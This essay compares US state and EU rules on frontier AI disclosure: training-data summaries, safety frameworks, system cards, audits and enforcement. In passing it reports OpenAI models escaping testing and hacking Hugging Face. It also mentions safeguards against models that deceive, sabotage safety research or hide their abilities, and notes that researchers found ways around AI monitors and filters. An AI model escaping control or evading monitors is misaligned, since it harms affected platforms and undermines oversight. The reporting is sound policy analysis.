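New York's legislature passed the original version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it covered models based partly on their training cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but complained in a memorandum that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had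 already agreed with legislators to change it, and the amending law replaced the original article with a text modeled on California's.

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the amended act gives the state some powers that California lacks. A developer that wants to send its confidential summaries on a different schedule needs the new office's agreement. Large developers must also file a statement every two years naming their main owners, and they pay the office's running costs. A regulator with its own staff and budget may matter more than the small differences in wording.

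Illinois went furthest, becoming the first of the three states to require independent audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits will begin in 2028, two years before the audits that California dropped would have begun. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay may not depend on what it finds. It must have access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

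This partly solves California's redaction problem, because somebody outside the company will see what the company redacted. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, may stop it from taking notes or copying documents, and may redact the version that the attorney general sees. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, but doesn't have to test the model. A company that carefully followed a weak framework could pass.

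Industry nearly won a concession in Illinois that it had failed to get in California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have excused a model's original developer when an unaffiliated person modified it. The final act doesn't contain that language.

The operative rules of all three laws mention training data only in the definition of a foundation model, which must be "trained on a broad data set". The argument that another law already covers training data is weaker in New York and Illinois, since neither act refers to a state counterpart of AB 2013. People there can read the summaries that companies post for California, but their own attorneys general can't enforce AB 2013. New York and Illinois more likely left training data out because they wanted to match California and copied SB 53's scope along with its wording. State Senator Mary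 Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315, said its purpose was to put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats.

New York could still add a training-data requirement. Its new office may consider further reporting or publication rules that would "facilitate safety and transparency", as long as they fit the purpose of the act. That would probably allow a rule requiring developers to disclose whether they had removed material on dangerous pathogens from their training data, but probably not one requiring them to list the copyrighted novels in it.

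## What developers report about dangerous capabilities in practice

SB 53 leaves developers to write their own safety frameworks and decide how much detail to put in their release reports. Some now publish a great deal. For one 2026 model, Anthropic published about sixteen pages on its chemical and biological weapons tests and less than a page on training data. Other companies have made promises so vague that nothing would count as breaking them. The US government has largely kept secret its own arrangement for testing models before release.

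### Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, covers two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. (Anthropic has since released version 5.2.) The company asked whether the model had reached either of two thresholds:

- CB-1: it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon.
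- CB-2: it could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

Anthropic ran five automated tests and set a mark in advance for what would count as a notable result on each.

| Threshold | What the test asks | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Can the model plan the whole process of acquiring a dangerous virus? (two tasks) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
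| CB-1 | Can it answer virology questions that include images? | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| CB-1 | Can it design DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make DNA to order, and that would form a dangerous virus? | Success for all 10 viruses with at least one method | 1 of 10 |
| CB-2 | Can it predict how RNA sequences will perform, and design better ones, from limited data? | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Above the mark |
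| CB-2 | Can it predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble? | Better than a specialized protein model | Above the mark |

Anthropic found it hard to be sure that the model had crossed the CB-1 threshold, but treats the model as if it had. Anthropic therefore runs filters that block dangerous requests in real time, controls who is exempt from the filters, and protects the model's weights against theft.

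The decision on CB-2 is more debatable. The model passed the mark on both relevant tests, and Anthropic concluded that on the RNA task it matched the top performers in the US job market. The company still decided the model was below CB-2, relying mostly on the judgment of people who had worked with it. Biology experts gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has given any Anthropic model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. Testers found that the model rarely produced new ideas and that it understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it.

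In an exercise that gave contrary evidence, five teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result is fairly close to what CB-2 describes, although the task was defensive and the biologists weren't novices.

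The testers also mostly used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found are worse in that version than in the released one, so the evidence that the model stays below CB-2 may understate what the released model can do. Anthropic acknowledges this modestly lowers its confidence. In an independent review of the public evidence, MCNAIR noted that the decision depends on evaluations that rely heavily on people.

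Anthropic withheld the details most useful to an attacker. The card doesn't name the ten viruses in the DNA test or describe the attack scenarios the experts developed. It still contains enough information for a reader to follow the reasoning and disagree with it.

The passage on training data is much less detailed, and the novelist would learn nothing from its short list of sources that wasn't already in Anthropic's California summary. Anthropic promises to use only platforms that share its belief in "fair and ethical compensation" for the people who rate answers and test the model, but it doesn't disclose their wages.

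### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Anthropic at least measured its model against thresholds it had already published. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) examined how much twelve companies commit to in their frameworks. The researchers, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

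Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere was last at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best company | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
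| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is deliberately demanding, so 18% doesn't mean a typical company does less than a fifth of what it reasonably could. The scores also measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third at 24%.

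The details are more worrying than the totals. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Most thresholds use terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of attacks they must stop. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their findings without interference.

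Some frameworks also became weaker. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly through the example of doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, but a later version refers only to "historical rates". xAI published a draft framework with specific thresholds, and Grok 4 then exceeded the ones for hacking. The company released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised to share test results, and left the thresholds out of its final framework in August 2025. xAI gave outsiders no explanation that would rule out Grok 4 as the reason, though the timing alone doesn't prove that it was. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a major promise to pause unilaterally, but it published its reasons at length.

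Six companies that had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, including Mistral, had not published one.

Anthropic's score may overstate what California can enforce. Stelling and colleagues scored a 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which they considered more comprehensive than its Frontier Compliance Framework. But Anthropic uses the compliance framework to meet California's SB 53.

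### An accusation under SB 53, and a hack that fell outside it

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the Midas Project's argument that, under OpenAI's own framework, this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

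OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber skill with the ability to work independently for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

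OpenAI's position has two weak points. It considered the rule unclear and resolved the ambiguity in its own favor using substitute tests for long-range autonomy, which it admitted it has no definitive way to measure. It could also have easily avoided the dispute by revising the framework, which SB 53 would have allowed. Even so, an ambiguous promise is hard to enforce. The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

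The accusation was possible only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its test results. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, also wrote the critique of Anthropic's training-data summary, so he has used both kinds of disclosure to check companies' claims.

In a more serious event later in the year, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is probably because the law's definition of a loss-of-control incident requires a death or injury. SB 53 therefore gave officials no right to a report on the kind of behavior that frontier-risk advocates had warned about.

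OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted legislators to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In their view, the state still has to decide how much detail a framework needs.

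### Models that the public never sees

A system card normally comes out with a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never get one. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, called "Model 2", and had no plans to release it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). SB 53 requires confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from such models, but doesn't specify what they should contain.

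*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of information that developers should disclose about models that do sensitive internal work, such as AI research, safety testing or generating training data, even if the public can use them too. It also discusses the risks of disclosing each type of information.

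| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosure | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on AI research tasks; share of computing used | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to race | Broad figures in public, details to regulators |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human direction | Reveals working methods; bad publicity | Public summary, details to trusted outsiders |
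| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, and how the developer tested it | Helps attackers, or the model itself, evade it | Redacted public account, documents shared securely |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access | Bad publicity; rivals with better practices may relax them | Public summary, confidential reviews |

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. They would start with four items that they think carry little risk: the worrying behaviors a developer watches for and its planned responses, the main differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards on internal models, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews.

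The list overlaps with training-data disclosure. If a developer reports that an internal model writes training data for its successor, harm-focused advocates learn something about where the data came from, and frontier-risk advocates that a flawed or misaligned model could pass its problems on to the successor.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may struggle to verify these reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a false report would leave a written record. That seems optimistic, since a company with poor safeguards has the most to lose from an honest account, and a written record deters it only if somebody can later discover that the report was false. Giving outsiders access to the models is a better solution. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models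 for a joint risk assessment.

### Government access before release

The US government can also examine some models before the public does. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

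But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, which is a fair description if companies that refuse to cooperate risk losing the right to sell their models.

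This is a strong form of regulator-only disclosure, because officials get the model itself and not just the developer's account of it. They can run their own tests, which is more than SB 53 gives California. But the public can't tell what the tests cover or what result would block a release. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was withholding information about the arrangement.

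There are good reasons to keep particular test results confidential, but far weaker ones for hiding the general rules. California publishes its rules on what developers must report to it in confidence, and publishing them doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Without similar information about the federal arrangement, frontier-risk advocates can't judge whether the tests are any good, and companies can't be sure officials treat them equally. Harm-focused advocates have no reason to expect the arrangement to reveal anything about data sources.

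### The reasons companies give for redactions

In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. It gave the full text to technical employees and planned to show it to some outside reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. In a broader risk report that month, Anthropic redacted a whole appendix, including its title.

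Outside reviewers can reduce the drawbacks of this secrecy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the broader report, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, but METR tries to indicate where its conclusions rest on private evidence.

Companies' worries about misuse are generally well founded. In September 2026 Anthropic described cases of people abusing its models between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases are evidence that misuse happens, but they don't show that published test results contribute to it. The argument for withholding information to prevent misuse is strong for test questions, working methods and attack scenarios, but weak for scores, since learning that Mythos 5.1 got 0.87 on a virology task gives a would-be attacker almost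 no practical help.

The security argument for withholding details has better evidence. Charnock and colleagues report that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers, using non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters, also found ways around them. Detailed knowledge of safeguards evidently helps people defeat them, which is a good reason not to publish it. But the companies used these findings to strengthen their filters, so the same evidence supports showing the details to trusted outsiders.

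Charnock and colleagues expect embarrassment to make developers reluctant to disclose, though Anthropic does not list it among its reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a partial counterexample to that expectation. It disclosed that bioweapon filters had been off for contractor chats, a lapse that lasted eleven months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company for revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose, but noted that this assumes it didn't leave out the worst ones.

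The evidence on competition is the weakest. Knowing how much computing power a company uses for internal research could plausibly help its rivals, but Charnock and colleagues point out that companies already publish similar facts when it suits them. For example, Anthropic has said that staff using its Mythos Preview model reported an average fourfold gain in productivity.

Yet redactions of sensitive business information can remove the figures readers most need. One of Anthropic's tests for dangerous automation of AI research is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. Anthropic says this hasn't happened, but it redacted many of the underlying measurements as sensitive from the public version of its August report, so readers can't see most of the evidence for that conclusion.

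## The EU AI Act: public training-data summaries and confidential safety reports

California put training-data disclosure and catastrophic-risk disclosure in separate laws, and New York and Illinois legislated only on catastrophic risk. The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of disclosure. Companies must publish a summary of their training data, but most of what they report about severe risks goes to a regulator in confidence.

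The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission's AI Office couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. In the year between, several large developers published almost nothing about their training data.

### Two articles and three audiences

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, whatever the company's size. The company must:

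- keep technical documentation about the model, which the AI Office can request;
- give information to downstream firms, meaning those that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and it sets no revenue threshold.

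Systemic risk is also broader than SB 53's catastrophic risk because it includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights. A model that discriminated against millions of people could in principle pose a systemic risk even if nobody died.

The table shows who receives which information. Its safety rows are based on the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Most leading Western developers have signed the Code.

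| Information | The public | Downstream firms | The AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Yes | Same as the public | Same, with the power to check it |
| Technical documentation | Only if the company chooses | The items meant for them, in confidence | On request |
| Safety framework | A summary, in some circumstances | Same as the public | Full text, without redactions |
| Report on a model's risks | A summary, in some circumstances | Same as the public | Full report |
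| Serious incidents | No requirement | No requirement | Yes |

The technical documentation in effect discloses information about training data only to regulators. An annex to the Act requires it to cover where the data came from, how much there was, and how the company selected it, filtered it, and checked it for bias. This is far more than OpenAI or Google posted for California.

But the AI Office receives this documentation only on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of one part of the Code, explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the Office's work at the time. The novelist from the opening example has no right to see the documentation.

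Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license don't have to keep this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. They still have to publish the training-data summary.

### What the summary must contain

AB 2013 left each company to design its own summary, but the EU has a standard form, set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The form covers every stage of training, including the later stages that shape a model's behavior.

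| Topic | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|
| Size | One of three ranges for each type of data; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | The name of each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether the company has licenses from rightsholders, and for which types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
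| Scraped websites | The crawlers' names and behavior, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether the company trained on chats with its models or data from its other products |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced it |
| Other sources | A narrative description, for example of scanned books or human ratings |
| Processing | How the company respected copyright owners' opt-outs and removed illegal content |

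The size ranges are nearly useless for leading models. The middle range for text spans a factor of ten thousand, and Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, had already exceeded it in 2024.

The list of domains may be the most informative item, since it could name many thousands of websites. Small and medium-sized companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The European Commission recommends that companies voluntarily tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected content from unlisted domains, which would be a limited form of membership access.

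The imagined chatbot company would find most of the form easy. It would name its crawler and list the domains that supplied the most text. It would tick a box to say that it had licensed some text, without naming the newspaper whose archive it bought. It would mention its foreign contractors in a sentence or two, without saying what it paid them.

If the company downloaded the pirated books as a ready-made collection that anyone could get for free, the collection counts as a public dataset. The company has to name it only if it makes up more than 3% of all the text from such datasets. If the company took 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the cut-off would be 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 novels, at perhaps 120,000 tokens each, comes to 24 billion, so the company could describe it in general terms without naming it.

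A newspaper is better placed than the novelist because it can look for its own domain in the list. But the list covers only sites that the company scraped itself. If the articles came from Common Crawl, the company names Common Crawl but doesn't have to list the sites in it. The newspaper could then search Common Crawl if it knew which of the many dated versions the company used.

Evidence of this kind matters in court. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice not to answer the questions about training, partly because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. The court does not have to follow this advice, but the opinion shows how a rightsholder without information about the training data can lose the chance to argue about training.

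The summaries might also be useful to frontier-risk advocates, because a company that used its own unreleased model to produce training data must provide information about that model. Few other provisions in training-data laws require companies to disclose anything about their internal models.

The form doesn't cover error rates for different groups, and it requires demographic facts about the data only where they are relevant and readily available. The Act regulates high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, separately. The AI Office can check that a company filled in the form correctly, but the Commission rules out work-by-work checks, so the Office won't settle whether the company used a particular book.

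### What campaigners asked for and the answer on trade secrets

The AI Office received more than 430 responses to its 2024 consultation on general-purpose AI, and 111 organizations and others later commented on its preliminary approach to the template. Open Future, a European think tank that works on open access to knowledge, had drafted its own template with the Mozilla Foundation. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) argued that leading companies had given up transparency to gain an edge over competitors. OpenAI had published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's.

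After the official template came out, Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) compared the two.

| Topic | Open Future and Mozilla | Official template |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | All | All |
| Size and composition | Precise figures | Three broad ranges, without the mix of sources |
| Scraped domains | Weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000, for each type of data | Top 10%, "in a representative manner" across types |
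| Licensed data | Detailed | Minimal |
| Processing | Technical details of filtering, anonymization, sampling and labeling | General descriptions |

The Commission adopted the campaigners' categories of data source and their broad account of who has a legitimate interest, which includes privacy, consumer protection and research as well as copyright. It did not adopt most of the detail they wanted.

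The result for scraped domains is mixed. If a crawler visited 20 million domains, a list of 10% would name two million, compared with the blueprint's 100,000. But Open Future points out that a company could compile a single list for all types of data, and sites that supplied most of the text might then keep the main sources of images or video off it. The template also doesn't specify how to compare the sizes of a video and an article.

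Open Future blames industry lobbying for the losses, but the Commission presents them as a balance that the Act requires. Recital 107, an explanatory passage in the Act, says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", taking account of trade secrets. The Commission therefore varied the level of detail by source. It requires the most detail about public datasets and very little about licensed ones, because the rightsholders are parties to the licenses. It does not require companies to disclose their exact mix of sources, to protect how they curate their data.

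Leaving out the mix is reasonable, since the proportions are close to a recipe. The argument about licensed data works for a newspaper that negotiated its own deal, but it is weaker for an author whose publisher or collecting society licensed thousands of books at once, because that author may never have heard of the deal. The rule for other private datasets is odder, because a company must name one only if its use is already publicly known, so readers mostly learn names they could have found elsewhere.

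These limits address xAI's main concern in its American lawsuit, because a company that bought access to a valuable and obscure archive could normally keep the archive's name secret in Europe.

In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller argue that even a fully completed form would reveal no meaningful secrets. They think the big developers all train on essentially the same public material, so their lists of domains would look nearly identical. They also suggest that the companies may be reluctant to make this obvious. If they are right, trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold the list, and a website owner would still want to see it.

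### The Code of Practice and its safety chapter

The Act itself requires the public summary. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, covers most of the other duties in three chapters written by separate groups of independent experts. A company can show that it complies by signing the Code or by some other means.

The Transparency chapter covers the technical documentation, which signatories keep for ten years after a model's release. They also give downstream firms any further information those firms need, normally within 14 days. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider publishing the documentation.

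The Copyright chapter is mostly about conduct. According to a summary on Mondaq, signatories may use only lawfully accessible works, without getting around technical protections, and must respect signals from owners who don't want AI companies to use their work. They must also try to stop their models from producing infringing copies, and name a contact for complaints. The novelist can write to that contact but has no right to an answer about a particular book.

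The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories also have to look for others. As set out by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, a developer's safety framework must include:

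- tiers of risk, and the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, with reasons;
- the safeguards that the developer would need at each tier;
- an estimate of when the developer will have a model in a higher tier than any of its current ones;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to go ahead;
- who in the company is responsible for which risks.

The developer must do a full risk assessment before release and report to the AI Office on what it did. At least once a year after that, it reviews whether it followed its own framework, and records each failure and the reason for it.

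SB 53 has no equivalent of the forecast or the yearly list of failures. It also doesn't require developers to submit an unredacted framework, whereas signatories give one to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The AI Act requires the AI Office to keep the information confidential.

The EU's rules give the public less safety information than California's. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, except for models that count as "similarly safe or safer". California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish without these conditions.

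This makes little difference for OpenAI or Anthropic, since Europeans can read what those companies publish for California. It could matter for Mistral, a French developer that signed the Code but, according to Stelling and colleagues, had not published a safety framework. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should have its full framework, but outside critics could not read it and use it to challenge Mistral, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI.

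Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies don't have to disclose some of their most important judgments, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, where companies would show what they decided but remain free to decide as they see fit. The complaint is fair when applied to disclosure to the public, but a little too strong when applied to the regulator, because signatories must justify their criteria for acceptable risk in their frameworks.

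Both groups of advocates were unhappy while the experts were drafting the Code. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that major copyright holders said the latest draft "sets the bar so low as to provide no meaningful assistance" to them. Days earlier, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act complained that the same draft heavily weakened the requirements to test for systemic risks. These complaints suggest that neither side was gaining at the other's expense.

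### Who signed, and what the refusals show

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI explained itself in a post on X in July 2025. It said it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would do great harm to innovation, and that the copyright provisions were overreach. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote on LinkedIn the same month that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act requires.

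xAI's choice is unusually direct evidence of where a company's resistance lies, because the three chapters came as separate documents and xAI picked one. It fits the company's lawsuit against AB 2013. The choice doesn't show that xAI takes safety disclosure more seriously than its competitors do, though. Most of what a company reports under the safety chapter stays with the AI Office, and xAI had already released Grok 4 without a model card. Signing up to confidential reporting on safety costs a company less than accepting copyright rules that somebody may cite in a lawsuit.

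Fear of publicity can't be the only explanation, since the Transparency chapter that xAI refused also deals mainly with confidential documents. xAI may have disliked the paperwork, or feared that downstream firms would pass on what they learned.

Meta's refusal is much weaker evidence about data. Kaplan objected to the whole Code and gave no indication that Meta would have signed if the experts had dropped the copyright chapter.

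Refusing to sign the code of practice doesn't remove any duty under the Act, and Meta and xAI have both published training-data summaries. Signing did not guarantee openness. OpenAI, Google and Mistral all signed, but Open Future documented that the new models they released in late 2025 came with no more than a short passage about training data. OpenAI's passage on GPT-5 was a single sentence.

### Grading the summaries

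Three researchers developed a method for grading the summaries and first applied it when only five were available. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March that four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI hadn't published summaries.

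Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which now runs the grading. The method draws on research into software quality management, and the criteria come from the Act and the Commission's explanatory notice. The lab scores each section of a summary and gives two overall grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Roughly, the first measures whether the company supplied the required information, and the second measures whether a reader could act on it.

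On August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most grades were around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. By December the lab had found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them. A selection of the grades from AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* follows.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
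|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | Luciole Base | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM3-3B | B+ | B+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | D | F |

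The top four are small developers or public projects that release their models openly. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries and all eight of Anthropic's got a D+ for usefulness. xAI did slightly better than either company, although it had fought California over a much shorter summary and refused to sign the Code's transparency chapter.

The top grades show that a small team can fill in the form properly, but not that OpenAI could do so as painlessly, because an open project that chose its data knowing it would have to account for it has less to fear from copyright suits. Having permission for the data seems to matter more than size. Midjourney is small but got a D and a D+, while Bria AI, which advertises its image models as trained on licensed pictures, got A+ for usefulness on both of its graded models even though it isn't a public project.

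In August the lab complained about:

- Websites. No company listed the domains it had crawled, although the template explicitly requires this. Reddit had sued Anthropic over alleged scraping, but the lab found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary.
- Common Crawl. Most companies named it without giving the version.
- Crawlers. Some companies, including Mistral, didn't name theirs, which makes it harder for a website owner to block them.
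- Wording. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, much like the "may include" in the California summaries.
- Illegal content. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.
- Location. The lab found some summaries almost by accident, on pages apart from the model's other documentation.

The missing domain lists are the most serious failure. They were the main thing the European template offered beyond California's law, and readers can see that they are absent without trusting anyone's grading scheme. The version numbers are also missing, so publishers can't search Common Crawl instead.

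The graders aren't neutral. Mozilla supported the research and campaigned for a more demanding template, and Gahntz leads the Mozilla Foundation's AI policy work. A grader with other views might raise some of the Cs to Bs. But the lab grades against the official text and publishes its evaluation notes, so a company that disagrees can dispute specific points.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. Fourteen are Google's, six are Anthropic's and four are OpenAI's. The count is preliminary, and some of the models may not need a separate summary. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol is only a variant of GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI could be entitled to rely on Luna's summary.

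More surprisingly, the list includes four models from IBM and two from Writer, and the lab found no summary from either company. Both signed the Code, and they had the two highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which they voluntarily answered 100 questions from academics. Perhaps the lab overlooked their summaries. If not, both companies failed to publish a summary that the law requires.

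### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents under Article 91, run its own tests of a model under Article 92, and require corrections under Article 93. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even €15 million is thousands of times the $2,500 per violation that California can seek over a training-data summary.

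The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described two sets of questions.

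| | Safety | Training data and copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Who received it | Some developers of the most advanced models | More than 30 AI companies |
| What the Commission asked about | Protection of models against theft, access for outside testers, use of outsiders' safety advice, monitoring after release | How the company complies with EU copyright rules |
| How it chose them | It left out some companies with which it was already in close contact | They hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions |

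A company that ignores a request can expect another, and then a fine for not answering. Virkkunen didn't name the recipients.

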